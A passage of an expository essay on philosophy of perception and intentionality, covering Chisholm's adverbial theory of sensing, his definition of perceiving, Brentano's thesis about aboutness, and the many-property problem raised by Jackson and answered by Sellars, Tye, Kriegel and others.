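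The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the rewording in stages. "Something appears white to me" becomes "I have a white appearance", and then, to remove the noun, "I am appeared white to". But "white" is still an adjective, so a reader may still ask what is white. The last stage makes it an adverb, so that the sentence mentions only the person: "I am appeared to whitely" or, a little less awkwardly, "I sense whitely".

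On Monday, when the woman sees the painted square, she is appeared to redly, and the square appears to her in that way. On Tuesday, when she hallucinates, she is again appeared to redly, but nothing appears to her. Her experience can be exactly the same on both days without a red thing being present on both. The rewording also avoids a problem about knowledge. If "I seem to see a green table" implied that there is a green sense-datum, we could reasonably ask the speaker for her evidence that it exists. On Chisholm's account, she is only reporting how she is appeared to, so there is no such thing to ask about.

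The adverbial account also makes the speckled hen less puzzling. A thing with many speckles must have a particular number of them, but a way of being appeared to does not have speckles. So someone can be appeared to in a many-speckled way without being appeared to in a 48-speckled way, or in a way specific to any other number.

Ducasse's version complicates this, because he held that sensing, like waltzing, is always done in some completely determinate manner. This need not imply a definite number of speckles, since the number might not be one of the respects in which manners of sensing differ. If sensing "48-speckledly" does differ from sensing "47-speckledly", Chisholm's earlier answer applies. The woman is in one state and not the other, but cannot tell which without counting.

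None of this proves that there are no sense-data. A defender of sense-data can accept the adverbial vocabulary and say that sensing redly *consists in* being aware of a red sense-datum. Chisholm's reason for not positing sense-data was parsimony, the principle that we should not assume more kinds of thing than we need. That is a good reason only if the adverbial account can explain everything that sense-data were meant to explain.

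### What it is to perceive something to be red

Chisholm used the paraphrase as one part of a definition of perceiving. *Propositional and nonpropositional perceiving* (1974) notes that he distinguished two senses of the verb. In one, a person perceives a thing, such as a fox. In the other she perceives something to be the case, for example that the thing is a fox. For this second sense Chisholm (1957), in *Perceiving*, gave a definition with four clauses. A person perceives something to be *f* if:

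1. it is *f*;
2. it appears to her in some way;
3. she takes it to be *f*;
4. she has adequate evidence for taking it to be *f*.

The first clause makes perceiving an achievement, so nobody can perceive a white square to be red. The second requires only that the thing appear in some way, not that it appear *f*, so someone can perceive a thing to be a key even though there may be no single way that keys look. In the third clause, taking something to be *f* means assuming or accepting that it is *f*. The fourth excludes lucky guesses.

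The requirement of adequate evidence is modest. In *Theory of Knowledge* (1966), Chisholm proposed that if a person believes she perceives something to have a sensible characteristic, such as a colour, then it is evident to her that the thing has that characteristic, though other facts can override this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who believes he is perceiving a unicorn but knows he has taken a drug that causes hallucinations.

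The second clause needs the most explanation. Chisholm defined "appears to her" in terms of causes, so it does not mean that she is already aware of the thing. Bogdan (1986), in *The Objects of Perception*, reconstructs the definition in stages, each excluding something the previous one allowed.

Chisholm starts from the idea that a thing appears to someone when it causes her to sense in some way. But the state of her brain also causes her to sense in that way, so he added that the thing must stimulate her sense receptors. Light waves stimulate them too, and she does not see light waves, so for vision he required that light travel from the thing to her eyes without further reflection. The painted square meets this condition, but the lamp that illuminates it does not, because the lamp's light reaches her after reflecting off the wall. Taken strictly, the condition also implies that people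 do not see their own faces in mirrors. Finally, a thing might trigger an image in her that is unrelated to its own character, so the way she senses must depend on the energy that the thing delivers to her receptors, and vary with it.

On Monday all four clauses hold. The square is red. Light from the square reaches the woman's eyes and causes her to sense redly, and how she senses would change if that light changed. She takes the square to be red, and she has adequate evidence that it is, since she is in ordinary daylight and has no reason for suspicion. So she perceives the square to be red.

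Chisholm's example of a mistake is a German speaker, Karl, who sees a fox and takes it to be a dog. The fox appears to him, and we can suppose that his evidence is good, because it is dusk and the village is full of dogs. But the fox is not a dog, so the first clause fails, and Karl does not perceive it to be one. He does perceive the fox, in the sense that applies to things, because for this Chisholm required only that it appear to him and that he take it to be something or other. Karl's error is in what he takes the fox to be, and explaining it doesn't require a doglike item for him to be aware of.

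Tuesday's hallucination falls further short of the definition. The definition begins "there is something such that", and when the woman hallucinates, there is nothing for its clauses to be true of. She is still appeared to redly and, if the hallucination deceives her, she still accepts that there is a red square on the wall.

The definition is probably too broad. Suppose the square is red, but a red lamp the woman hasn't noticed would make it look red even if it were white. All four clauses hold, yet she seems to be right only by luck. In 1963 Edmund Gettier used similar cases against several definitions of knowledge, including Chisholm's.

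Another objection, from Bogdan, is that the causal condition does not settle what a person perceives. A table is a collection of molecules, so if the table appears to someone, so does a collection of molecules. Chisholm could accept this, since he said that if Mr Jones is secretly a thief, people who see Mr Jones see a thief, though they have no reason to think he is one. In the same way, someone who sees the table sees a collection of molecules without taking it to be one.

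Bogdan's point is harder to answer when he applies it to parts. The light that reaches her eyes comes from the table, but also from the table's near surface and from particular particles in that surface, none of which is identical with the table. Neither the physics of the light nor the firing of her nerves determines which of these she perceives. Chisholm meant his third clause, about the beliefs she goes on to have, as a condition on whether she perceives at all. He did not mean it to determine which thing she perceives, though it is natural to say that she perceives the table because her beliefs are about it.

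### Aboutness in taking and accepting

The causal clause does not specify what any state is of or about. Sensing redly is a condition of the person, and her relation to the square is that it causes this condition. The third clause introduces aboutness. The statement that a sailor takes some rocks to be the reef does not imply that they are the reef or that they are not. Chisholm counted this as one of the marks of a statement about something intentional. He begins the last chapter of *Perceiving* by saying that he has finished with adequate evidence and appearing, and that assuming, or accepting, still needs examination.

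Chisholm removed inner objects from sensing but kept aboutness in perceiving, and attributed it to belief and related attitudes. Reid had divided perception similarly, but he treated sensations as signs of external things, whereas Chisholm used a causal condition.

This division has an awkward consequence for hallucination. Suppose that on Tuesday the woman knows she is hallucinating and does not accept that anything in the room is red. Then, under the definition, nothing in her perceptual state is about a red square. It still seems natural to call it a hallucination *of* a red square. Chisholm could say that "of a red square" just classifies her state as the sort that red squares normally produce. That description is comparative, and it makes the state's connection with red squares external to the experience, much as when we call a scar a "knife wound".

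Alston, who defended the theory of appearing, thought the division left out what is most distinctive of perception. He describes sitting in his study with his eyes shut, remembering the trees in his front yard. When he opens his eyes, the trees are present to him in a way that they were not before. He explains this by saying that appearing is a basic relation between the trees and the person, which we cannot analyse into a cause, a manner of sensing and a belief. An adverbialist can agree that a great deal changes when he opens his eyes, since he begins to sense in a very rich way, but on her account that change alone is not awareness of trees. Alston's description of the experience is more natural, but his view has difficulty with hallucination, because when someone hallucinates a tree there is no tree to stand in the relation.

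### Understanding "redly"

We may also not understand the adverbs at all. We can explain the made-up adverb "waltzily" by describing the steps of a waltz, but when we try to explain what it is to sense redly, we seem to fall back on mentioning red things. If we cannot explain this manner of sensing without mentioning an object, perhaps the adverb still refers to one implicitly.

If the objects in question are tomatoes and painted squares, the doubt does not help sense-datum theorists. An adverbialist can say that to sense redly is to sense in the way that red things normally make people sense. This description refers to red things in the world, not to inner objects. But it is comparative, and Chisholm also needed a noncomparative description.

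The logical empiricist Hans Reichenbach had argued that we cannot describe how something appears without comparing it to something else. To say that something appears white, he thought, is to say that it resembles things seen before. Without the comparison, the statement would be empty, as if one had merely assigned a number to the present experience. Chisholm replied that this confuses telling someone how a thing appears with thinking about how it appears. To tell you how something appears to me, I must relate it to something familiar to you, but it does not follow that I must relate it to something else to think about how it appears to me. He asked whether, if thinking about one thing always required relating it to a second, thinking about the second would require a third. If not, then we can sometimes think of a thing as having a property without relating it to anything else, and it is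 not clear why we could not do so with the first.

Chisholm also considered the objection that anyone who uses the word "white" relies on how people have used it before, and so is also talking about those past uses. He answered that we should separate what a speaker means from what she assumes about her words. Suppose a Frenchman with poor English says "There are apples in the basket", meaning that there are potatoes in it. If we correct his English, we show him nothing about the basket. Similarly, when we report how something now appears, we may rely on having learned "white" from snow and paper without saying anything about snow and paper.

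This is a good reply to the claim that noncomparative statements are impossible, and Alston provides some of the support it needs. He holds that nobody can grasp the noncomparative idea of looking red without having experienced that look. On this view, we understand "redly" from having sensed redly, just as sense-datum theorists would say that we understand "red" from having been aware of something red.

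The reply is less complete when the adverb has to be more complicated than "redly". We understand "a red square" because we know how one thing can be both red and square. If there is no such thing, the adverbialist has to explain how "redly" and "squarely" combine. Frank Jackson's objection to adverbialism starts from this point.

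## Chisholm on whether aboutness can be defined in physical terms

In Chisholm's definition of perceiving, only the clause that the perceiver takes something to be red involves aboutness. In the last chapter of *Perceiving*, he asked whether we can define this attitude in the vocabulary we use for merely physical things. If we can, Brentano was wrong to say that no physical phenomenon has anything like the aboutness of mental ones.

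### Three marks of an intentional sentence

Brentano had written about mental phenomena themselves. Chisholm thought he could state Brentano's claim more precisely by looking at the sentences we use to describe them. For example, Diogenes, the Greek philosopher who lived in a tub, could have looked for an honest man even if there were none, but he could not have sat in his tub unless it existed. Looking for something and sitting in something both seem to relate Diogenes to a thing, but only sitting requires that thing to exist. Chisholm thought the peculiarity lay in looking for something, which is unlike anything purely physical. He did not conclude that Diogenes was related to a peculiar object that lacks existence.

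He proposed three marks, and counted a simple sentence as intentional if it has at least one of them.

1. The sentence contains a name or description, and neither the sentence nor its denial implies that anything answers to that name or description, or that nothing does. "Diogenes looked for an honest man" has this mark, since there may or may not be honest men whether he looked for one or not.
2. The sentence contains a clause that is itself true or false, and neither the sentence nor its denial implies that the clause is true, or that it is false. "James believes there are tigers in India" has this mark.
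3. The sentence contains a name or description, and if we replace it with another that picks out the same thing, the new sentence does not follow. In 1944 most people knew that Eisenhower was the one in command. Eisenhower was the man who would succeed Truman, but people did not know in 1944 that the man who would succeed Truman was the one in command.

The first two marks apply to a sentence's denial as well as to the sentence itself. "He is able to visit India" does not imply that he will visit India, so it may look like a sentence about a belief or a wish. But "He is not able to visit India" implies that he does not visit, which excludes the original sentence. A compound sentence is intentional if any of its parts is. "If Parsifal sought the Holy Grail, he was a Christian" counts because "Parsifal sought the Holy Grail" is intentional.

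The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that sentences about knowledge do not fit these marks. If Tom knows that Cicero denounced Catiline, then Cicero existed and did denounce him. This is not a serious problem for Chisholm, who required a sentence to have only one of the marks and introduced the third with knowing and perceiving in mind. For example, Tom may know that Cicero denounced Catiline without knowing that Tully did, although "Tully" is another name for Cicero.

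Two of the encyclopedia's other cases are harder to answer. Seeing a man seems a clear case of a mental state directed at something, yet "She saw Romain Gary" has none of the marks. If she saw Gary, a French writer, she also saw Ajar, because Ajar was another name for Gary, and she could not have seen him if he had not existed. Laws of nature create the opposite problem, because statements of law seem to have the third mark although laws are not mental. Suppose the things that conduct electricity happen to be exactly the things on a list in someone's notebook. It may be a law that copper conducts electricity, but it is not a law that copper is on the list.

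So the marks do not coincide with aboutness. Chisholm called them a working criterion. He could reply that anyone who perceives Gary also takes him to be something or other, and that we report this in a sentence that does have a mark. He has no equally quick answer about laws. In *Intentionality and the Theory of Signs*, an earlier version of the argument, Chisholm (1952) admitted that statements of possibility and probability also met the criterion he then used. He said there were plausible ways to analyse them but left open whether those analyses were adequate.

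### The cash register

Chisholm used these marks to restate Brentano's thesis as a claim about language. He held that we can express everything we believe about merely physical things without intentional sentences, except perhaps for comparisons such as "Some lizards look like dragons". But to describe believing, perceiving or wanting, we must use either intentional sentences or terms that we do not need for describing physical things.

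The thesis allows that we sometimes talk about physical things in intentional sentences. Chisholm's example is "The cash register knows that 7 and 5 are 12". He replaced it with the statement that pressing the keys for 7 and 5 makes the register produce a slip with "12" on it. This statement has none of the marks, and the original was just a colourful way of making it. In the 1952 paper he treated talk of a roof being vulnerable to future hurricanes the same way, since it means only that the roof would be damaged if there were hurricanes. He thought that someone who says the purpose of an acorn is to grow into an oak is talking either about the acorn's tendencies or about some agent's purpose.

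The same test applies to any machine that people describe as knowing or believing something. The test is whether we can replace that description with a sentence in familiar physical terms without losing anything we meant by it. The machine's complexity doesn't matter, and neither does whether an engineer could predict its behaviour from its circuits. Perhaps a scientist could in principle predict a person's behaviour from her brain, too.

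Suppose a cash register prints "13" and we say that it has made a mistake. A worn gear explains why it printed those marks, but the marks are a mistake only because of what people mean by them and what they built the register to do. On Chisholm's approach, we can divide the remark into a physical statement about the register and an intentional one about its makers and users. Now suppose we came across a machine and could neither restate our talk of its beliefs in physical terms nor trace that talk back to people in this way. We could say that the machine had psychological states, or we could say that some nonpsychological things need intentional description, which would make Chisholm's thesis false. His test does not determine which we should say.

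Chisholm's mention of special terms blocks an easy way of avoiding intentional sentences. Instead of saying that a man takes something to be a deer, we could say that his "perceptual environment is deer-inclusive". Russell had suggested replacing "I perceive a cat" with "I am cat-perceptive". These replacements have none of the marks of intentional sentences, but presumably nobody can explain what they mean without talking about taking and perceiving.

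This part of the thesis also covers Chisholm's own expression "She is appeared to redly." It contains a term that we do not need when describing physical things, yet he did not think that sensing is about anything. If we cannot replace a term with physical vocabulary, this may show that the term is psychological, but not that the state it describes has an object. Chisholm relied on the marks to show that a state has an object.

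### Defining thoughts by words

To refute the thesis, someone would have to define believing or taking without using intentional sentences or special terms. A. J. Ayer had suggested defining thought by linguistic behaviour, so that a man is thinking of a unicorn if, among other things, he is disposed to use symbols that designate unicorns. Chisholm replied that this only moves the problem from thought to language. The sentence "In German, *Einhorn* designates unicorns" has the first mark, because neither it nor its denial implies anything about whether there are unicorns. Words are physical noises or marks on paper, but they designate things only because people use them to do so. Chisholm quoted the philosopher John Hospers, who compared the meaning of a sentence to the light of the moon, which comes from the sun.

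Ayer's proposal might still succeed if someone could define "designates" in terms of behaviour alone. The logician Rudolf Carnap had offered a behavioural definition of a word's "intension", which is roughly the condition a thing must meet for the word to apply to it. He proposed that a word's intension for a speaker is the condition a thing must meet for the speaker to be willing to ascribe the word to it. Chisholm took such willingness to mean that the speaker would answer yes to a question such as "*Hund?*" in the presence of the thing.

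Karl, the German speaker who mistakes a fox for a dog, would answer yes if asked "*Hund?*" in front of the fox. The fox therefore meets the condition for Karl to ascribe the word to it, and the definition implies that *Hund*, as Karl uses it, applies to that fox. But *Hund* means dog for Karl, as for other German speakers, so his answer is mistaken.

Even if Karl is usually right about dogs, we can't define a word's intension as the condition that a thing must meet, more often than not, for him to ascribe the word to it, because he could be wrong about other things every time. Suppose this is the only fox Karl has ever met. He has never been willing to call a fox *Fuchs* in its presence, so the definition implies that *Fuchs*, for Karl, does not apply to the fox. And if he believes in unicorns, and the one time he thinks he sees one it is a horse, then the horse satisfies the definition for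 *Einhorn*.

The obvious correction is to make the intension the condition Karl must *believe* a thing meets before he will ascribe the word to it. This gives the right answer about the fox, but the definition now uses "believe", so we cannot use it to define belief. Carnap later accepted that we should define "designates" in terms of "believes".

### Signs as substitutes

Another approach begins with signs rather than words. When a dog has learned that a bell precedes its food, the bell is a sign of food to the dog, and we might hope to explain this in terms of stimulus and response. According to the substitute-stimulus theory, one thing is a sign of another for an animal if it affects the animal in a similar way to how the other would have. For example, the bell makes the dog salivate, as food does.

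Chisholm asked how similar the bell's effects must be to those of food. If the bell must have only some of the effects of food, every stimulus is a sign of every other, because they all cause some activity in the nerves. If it must have all of them, the dog must try to eat the bell. If it must have effects that only food can have, only food can be a sign of food.

The psychologist Charles Osgood's more careful version required a sign to produce part of the behaviour that the thing itself produces, and to do so because the animal had encountered the two together. Chisholm objected that he himself had never seen the President of the United States, so by this definition no announcement could signify to him that the President was about to arrive.

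Hans Reichenbach, who had also denied that we can describe appearances without comparing them, applied the same idea directly to taking. He proposed that a person takes something to be a dog if she is in a bodily state that she is in whenever a dog stimulates her senses. But being alive is one of those states, so every living person would always be taking something to be a dog. Reichenbach replied by requiring her body to have all the neural properties that it must have whenever a dog stimulates her senses. But then she would take a dog to be a dog whenever one stimulated her senses, so nobody could ever mistake a dog for something else.

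In a footnote, Chisholm considered a stricter version, which uses only bodily states that a person is in whenever a dog stimulates her and cannot be in otherwise. He replied that nobody knows whether such states exist, so we could not know whether anyone ever takes anything to be a dog. The stricter version would also make Karl's mistake impossible, because a fox could not put him in a state that he can be in only when a dog stimulates him.

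### Expecting an aunt

Chisholm thought that expectation offered the best hope of refuting Brentano. In the 1952 paper, he calls a view of this kind the preparatory-stimulus theory. On this theory, the bell has to change how the dog will respond when food comes or fails to come, but it does not have to affect the dog as food would.

As Chisholm formulated the definition, to expect an event is to be in a bodily state that would be fulfilled if and only if the event occurred, or disrupted if and only if it did not. We must then explain "fulfil" and "disrupt" without mentioning expectation. We might explain fulfilment as reinforcement, and disruption as surprise or shock, understood as a disturbance of the body. Chisholm conceded that this might work for the dog, whose state we may one day be able to specify in physiological terms. If so, some simple sign situations are not intentional in his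 sense.

Chisholm denied that the definition works for people. Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within 25 minutes, so by the definition he is in a state that meeting her there would fulfil, or that not meeting her would disrupt. But he might meet her and take her for someone else, or meet a stranger and take the stranger for his aunt. He would then be surprised even though he had met her, or satisfied even though he had not. We can avoid this by adding that he must perceive that the person is his aunt, but "perceive" is one of the terms we hoped to define.

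In any case, that addition is not enough. If Jones is at the railway station but believes it is the bus terminal, meeting his aunt may surprise him. If his visit is short and he does not much care about her, he may feel nothing whether she is there or not. We might add that he looks for her, but "looks for" is another intentional expression, and something he wants more may still distract him. Each correction brings in something else that Jones perceives, believes or wants.

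R. B. Braithwaite's account of belief has the same difficulty. He suggested that a person believes something if he acts in ways that would tend to satisfy his desires if it were true but not if it were false. Chisholm replied that people have gone over Niagara Falls wishing to survive and rightly believing that the water below was deep. Their actions did not tend to satisfy that wish, because some of their other beliefs were false or they did not know enough.

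### Whether thought or language comes first

Ayer's proposal raises a larger question, which Chisholm discussed with the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars in letters they wrote in 1956 and published two years later. Sellars thought that we understand what it is for a thought to be about something by modelling thoughts on meaningful speech. On his view, we can understand what words mean before we have any idea of inner thoughts, though he did not deny that thoughts occur inside us and cause us to speak. When someone tells us that *Hund* means dog in German, he held, she is telling us that *Hund* has the same role in German that "dog" has in English, rather than describing what goes on in German speakers' minds.

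Chisholm answered that without language thoughts would be cruder but still about things, whereas no mark or noise would mean anything if there were no thoughts. Sellars could accept much of this, because it concerns what aboutness depends on, not how we come to understand it. Their main disagreement was over whether we can describe the role of *Hund* without mentioning what its speakers believe. The example of Karl's fox suggests that the role is more than a pattern in what people say, since the role must make his use of the word incorrect. Sellars agreed that it involves rules of correct use, so even if his theory is true, it does not define aboutness in terms of behaviour alone.

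In the letters Chisholm did little more than state his position. In *The Primacy of the Intentional* (1984), he defended it by trying to build a theory of language on it. He said we should start from either thought or language, depending on which yields the simpler conceptual scheme. His own scheme uses three undefined intentional concepts: attributing a property to something, considering something as having a property, and endeavouring to bring something about.

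In this theory, a person can directly attribute properties only to herself. She attributes properties to another thing indirectly, through a relation that she has only to that thing. Suppose a woman attributes to herself the property of living opposite exactly one person, who is married. If exactly one person does live opposite her, she thereby believes that person to be married. Now suppose a man believes that exactly one person is persecuting him and that this person is diabolical, when nobody is persecuting him. He still attributes a property to himself, but his belief only purports to be about someone else. Chisholm could therefore describe such beliefs without supposing that there are persecutors who do not exist.

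He described perception in the same way. When a woman takes a leaf to be green, only the leaf appears to her in a certain way. She attributes to herself that exactly one thing appears to her in that way and that it is green. In *Perceiving*, the way she is appeared to did not help make her belief a belief about the leaf. Here it supplies the relation by which she picks the leaf out. This is an improvement, but it requires that nothing else appear to her in that way. Bogdan's difficulty about parts then returns, because the near surface of the leaf seems to appear to her in that way too.

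Chisholm's account explains words last, in terms of thought. A speaker uses a name to designate a thing if, in trying to convey a thought, he utters the name and intends it to make that thing the object of the thought he causes in the hearer. Chisholm distinguished conveying a thought from merely causing one. If a man wears a chef's hat to make a woman think he is a cook, he causes that belief without conveying anything. But if he told her the day before that he could not reveal his profession but would come in his working clothes, he conveys that he is a cook, because she realises that he means her to think so. There may well be a causal explanation of why hearing a name makes someone think of a certain city, but Chisholm said that this would not explain what it is to think of the city.

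If these definitions work, one can explain the reference of words by the aboutness of thoughts. They do not rule out explaining the aboutness of thoughts by the reference of words, and Chisholm worked out only one of the two schemes he wanted to compare. His scheme also assumes that people can grasp properties and attribute them, without saying what about a person makes her attribute greenness rather than roundness to a leaf.

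### Quine's opposite conclusion

W. V. Quine accepted Chisholm's claim about vocabulary but drew the opposite conclusion from it. Simpson points out in *Brentano y Quine* that Quine examined Chisholm's linguistic thesis in *Word and Object* (1960), not Brentano's original thesis that aboutness is an ultimate feature of mental events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Quine as agreeing that there is "no breaking out of the intentional vocabulary". He thought we could conclude either that this vocabulary is indispensable and needs its own science or, as he did, that it has no basis and a science of it would be empty.

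Quine's main reason was an argument about translation. He held that two linguists could write manuals for translating a foreign language that both fit everything the speakers are disposed to say but give conflicting translations of some sentences. He thought there would then be no fact about which manual is right. When we report what a foreign speaker believes, we put the belief into a sentence of our own, so the report is no better founded than the translation. Quine still allowed talk of beliefs for everyday purposes, but excluded it from any strict description of reality.

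The failure of definitions does not by itself favour either philosopher. Someone sure that Karl took the fox for a dog will think that a vocabulary which cannot express this fact leaves something out, while someone sure that physics provides the vocabulary for all the facts will think that there was, strictly, no such fact. Most philosophers attracted to physicalism, the view that everything is physical, have been unwilling to deny such facts. They have looked for a way to accept both physicalism and the existence of beliefs, which requires rejecting Quine's choice.

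### Whether every definition must fail

Chisholm did not claim to have proved that aboutness can't be defined in physical terms. He ended the 1952 paper by saying that the "presumption" was in Brentano's favour until someone produced a successful analysis. In *Perceiving* he allowed that someone might analyse human beliefs into simple expectancies like the dog's, and claimed only "some justification" for Brentano's thesis. His evidence was that a handful of definitions had failed, most of them from the behaviourist psychology and philosophy of his time.

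The definitions fail for recurring reasons, which makes the argument stronger than a list of separate failures. One reason is that people make mistakes, so we cannot tell what a person's state is about just from what causes it. Another is that no single belief or expectation has a fixed effect on what a person does or feels. Jones's expectation leads to surprise only if he also has certain beliefs, desires and perceptions. This is a good reason to think nobody will define expecting, or believing, on its own in physical terms.

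The need to mention Jones's desires in explaining his expectation is not a good reason to think that nobody could define expectation and desire together. We cannot explain what a king is in chess without mentioning check, or what check is without mentioning the king, but we can explain both at once by giving the rules of the game. Philosophers such as David Lewis later proposed to define mental terms similarly, by describing how perceptions, beliefs and desires jointly lead from stimulation to action. Such a definition may fail for other reasons, but not because it mentions one mental state in explaining another.

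Chisholm's argument is about the vocabulary we need, so even if it succeeds completely, a person's believing something might still consist in physical facts about her, though no physical sentence means the same as "she believes it". Similarly, water is H₂O, but nobody could have discovered this by reflecting on what people meant by "water". Later naturalistic theories of aboutness are mostly attempts to explain what it consists in, so they don't need to include a physical sentence with the same meaning. They still have to account for Karl, because any physical condition they propose must allow a fox to cause a state that is about dogs.

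## The many-property problem and the attempts to solve it

Chisholm thought that we cannot describe a belief without saying what it is about, but that we can describe an experience with adverbs alone. The adverbs work well enough when someone senses redly, but in 1975 Frank Jackson argued that they fail when she seems to see two coloured shapes at once.

### Jackson's dilemma

Suppose that on Wednesday the woman hallucinates a red square beside a green circle, and on Thursday a red circle beside a green square. These experiences are plainly different. In *On the Adverbial Analysis of Visual Experience* (1975), Jackson raised the problem of how an adverbialist can describe the difference.

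The obvious description of Wednesday's experience is that she senses redly and squarely and greenly and roundly. The order of the adverbs makes no difference, so the same description is equally true of Thursday's experience. It lists two colours and two shapes without pairing them. Matching each property to the right object is called binding, and it is also a problem for artificial neural networks.

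The adverbialist can build the pairing into the adverbs. On Wednesday the woman senses red-squarely and green-roundly, and on Thursday she senses red-roundly and green-squarely. This separates the two experiences, but it loses the obvious inference from sensing a red square to sensing something red. "She senses redly" does not follow from "She senses red-squarely", because the hyphen makes "red-squarely" a single word, in which "red" has no more separate meaning than "car" has in "carpet".

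If the adverbialist replies that "red-squarely" means "redly and squarely", the inference is valid again, but the theory no longer distinguishes Wednesday's experience from Thursday's. A sense-datum theorist avoids both problems. On her view, there are two sense-data on Wednesday, one red and square and the other green and round. The inference is valid because whatever is red and square is red.

Justin D'Ambrosio points out in *A New Perceptual Adverbialism* (2019) that ordinary adverbs raise the same difficulty. Suppose John makes one error that is horrible and unforgivable, and another that is harmless and forgivable. If we say only that he erred horribly, unforgivably, harmlessly and forgivably, we can't tell whether the horrible error or the harmless one was unforgivable. We fix this by saying that John erred twice and describing each occasion separately, and nobody concludes that errors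 are strange inner objects.

### Counting sensings

Wilfrid Sellars gave a similar answer about sensing in the same issue of the journal as Jackson's paper. According to Corti's (2022) reconstruction in *Demystifying the myth of sensation*, Sellars thought Jackson had assumed that a person can perform only one act of sensing at a time, as she can take only one breath at a time. He suggested that even a breath might consist of two simultaneous breaths, one through each nostril. Similarly, one act of sensing might have other acts of sensing as parts.

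On this view, the woman's experience on Wednesday includes two sensings. We can write the idea like this, where ∃ means "there is" and ∧ means "and":

∃e₁(Sensing(e₁) ∧ Redly(e₁) ∧ Squarely(e₁)) ∧ ∃e₂(Sensing(e₂) ∧ Greenly(e₂) ∧ Roundly(e₂))

Thursday's experience has a different formula, because in it the same sensing is done both redly and roundly. The lost inference is also valid again. If there is a sensing done redly and squarely, there is a sensing done redly.

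Sellars used a more cumbersome wording, in which a person senses "(a red and triangular object)-ly", and he insisted on both "a" and "object". The "a" marks this as one sensing. He included "object" because he thought we understand ways of sensing only by analogy with the properties of physical objects. In his theory, we first posit sensations to explain why someone who is hallucinating says what she would normally say in front of a red triangle. The sensation must have features that correspond to being red and triangular, although it is neither.

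He extended the analogy to relations. If two objects touch, they normally cause two sensings related "adjoining-ly". So on Wednesday, if the two shapes touch, the woman senses (a red and square object)-ly adjoining-ly (a green and round object)-ly. He also thought the adverbs inherit their logic from the words for physical properties, so we may infer "redly" from the longer adverb just as we infer "red" from "red and square".

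Sellars knew that simply postulating this structure might look like "theft instead of honest toil". The charge is only partly fair, because the woman's reports on Wednesday and Thursday pair colours with shapes differently, so something in the states that cause those reports must differ accordingly. This is a reason to believe in some such structure, though not necessarily in separate sensings.

The more serious worry is that if sensings have their own counterparts of colour and shape and are arranged side by side, they are simply sense-data. They resemble Lee's sense-data, which are red★ rather than red. But Sellars did not think that the woman is aware of her sensings as such. They cause her to think and speak as she does, so they are vehicles rather than inner objects of awareness.

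To count sensings, he proposed that two visual sensings that a person has at one time are the same sensing if and only if they share every sensory attribute. So if the woman hallucinates two red squares that look exactly alike, her sensings must differ in an attribute corresponding to position, or they would count as one.

In *How to be an adverbialist about phenomenal intentionality* (2018), Banick also recommends that adverbialists treat experiences as events. He argues that if they treat a way of experiencing as a psychological type that the person instantiates, their theory becomes a rewording of the relational views they reject.

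### Tye's structured adverbs

Michael Tye defended Sellars in the same issue. He proposed deriving the adverb grammatically, from "I have a sensation of a red square" to "I have an of-a-red-square sensation" to "I sense a-red-square-ly". On Wednesday, then, the woman senses a-red-square-ly and a-green-circle-ly. To infer that she senses a-red-object-ly, we have to drop the green circle and then get from "a-red-square-ly" to "a-red-object-ly". The first step is easy, but D'Ambrosio objects that the hyphens block the second because they turn the phrase into a word without logical parts.

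In 1984, and at greater length in a 1989 book, Tye replaced the hyphens with an operator that joins two adverbs and marks the two ways of sensing as coinciding. To sense redly-coinciding-with-squarely is, roughly, to sense as people normally do when they look at something both red and square. Because the operator joins two separate adverbs, Tye could give it a rule that lets us infer either one. Corti considers this solution similar to Sellars's, though it does not require us to count sensings.

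### Kriegel's determinables and determinates

Uriah Kriegel, who extends adverbialism from perception to thought, accepts that adverbs such as "red-squarely" have no logical parts but denies that the inference needs them. "Jill ate a raspberry" implies "Jill ate a berry" because of what raspberries are, regardless of how "raspberry" is spelled.

Philosophers call a general property, such as being coloured, a "determinable", and a more specific version of it, such as being red, a "determinate". Anything that has the determinate must also have the determinable. Kriegel proposes that thinking red-squarely is a determinate of thinking redly. On this view, anyone who thinks red-squarely must also think redly, regardless of the grammar of the adverbs.

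Alex Grzankowski, in *The Determinable-Determinate Relation Can't Save Adverbialism* (2018), objects that whatever has a determinable must also have one of its determinates. A blue stone, for example, must be some particular shade of blue. So if thinking red-squarely is a determinate of thinking squarely, anyone who thinks squarely must do so in one of the more specific ways.

That seems false. Suppose Mary's desk is covered in simple puzzle pieces, and she comes to believe that one of them is a square. She need not think of a red square, a bumpy square or any other more specific kind. Grzankowski also imagines a thinker with only two concepts, one of an object called Tony and one of redness. This thinker can think that Tony is red, but cannot have any of the more specific thoughts that Kriegel's account seems to require.

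Kriegel might reply that thinking of a square without giving it any colour is itself a specific way of thinking squarely. Mary would then have a determinate of thinking squarely without having a second, more detailed thought. This reply may work, but it makes the relation between thinking squarely and its determinates unlike the one between blue and its shades.

 

Navy and turquoise differ in how they are blue, but thinking of a red square and thinking of a colourless one do not differ in how they are about squares. Grzankowski notes that being red and square is also not a determinate of being red, so Kriegel cannot derive the relation between the thoughts from the properties they are about. Without that support, the only clear reason to count thinking red-squarely as thinking redly is that we already know the inference from one to the other is good.

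Grzankowski thinks the proposal would do no better for perception. Someone in a pitch-dark room may be visually presented with blackness but no shape. An adverbialist could again say that sensing blackly without any shape is a specific way of sensing blackly. Breckenridge proposes this kind of view for vision in *The Many Property Problem*, a chapter of his 2018 book. He holds that an experience occurs in many ways at once, and that some of the more specific ways are determinates of more general ones.

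### Dinges's many-relations problem

Dinges (2015), in *The many-relations problem for adverbialism*, made Jackson's problem harder by adding relations. D'Ambrosio explains this with an example in which Jane senses three objects, and the red one is both brighter than the green one and to the left of the yellow one.

Suppose Jane has an experience as of one red object that is brighter than a green object and to the left of a yellow one. An adverbialist might say that she senses redly-brighter-than-greenly and redly-left-of-yellowly. This description also fits an experience as of two red objects, one brighter than a green object and the other to the left of a yellow one. The adverbialist has to convey that the same red item stands in both relations. In logic, we do this by repeating a variable, as in "there is an x such that x is red, x is brighter than a green thing and x is to the left of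 a yellow thing". But a variable has to stand for something, and an adverbialist says there may be no red thing.

Dinges shows that Tye's operators cannot handle such cases. Sellars may be able to, because his variables can stand for sensings. He could say that one sensing, done redly, bears the counterpart of "brighter than" to a second sensing and the counterpart of "left of" to a third. Corti leaves open whether this works, but it makes the theory depend more heavily on there being separate, countable sensings.

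### D'Ambrosio's semantics

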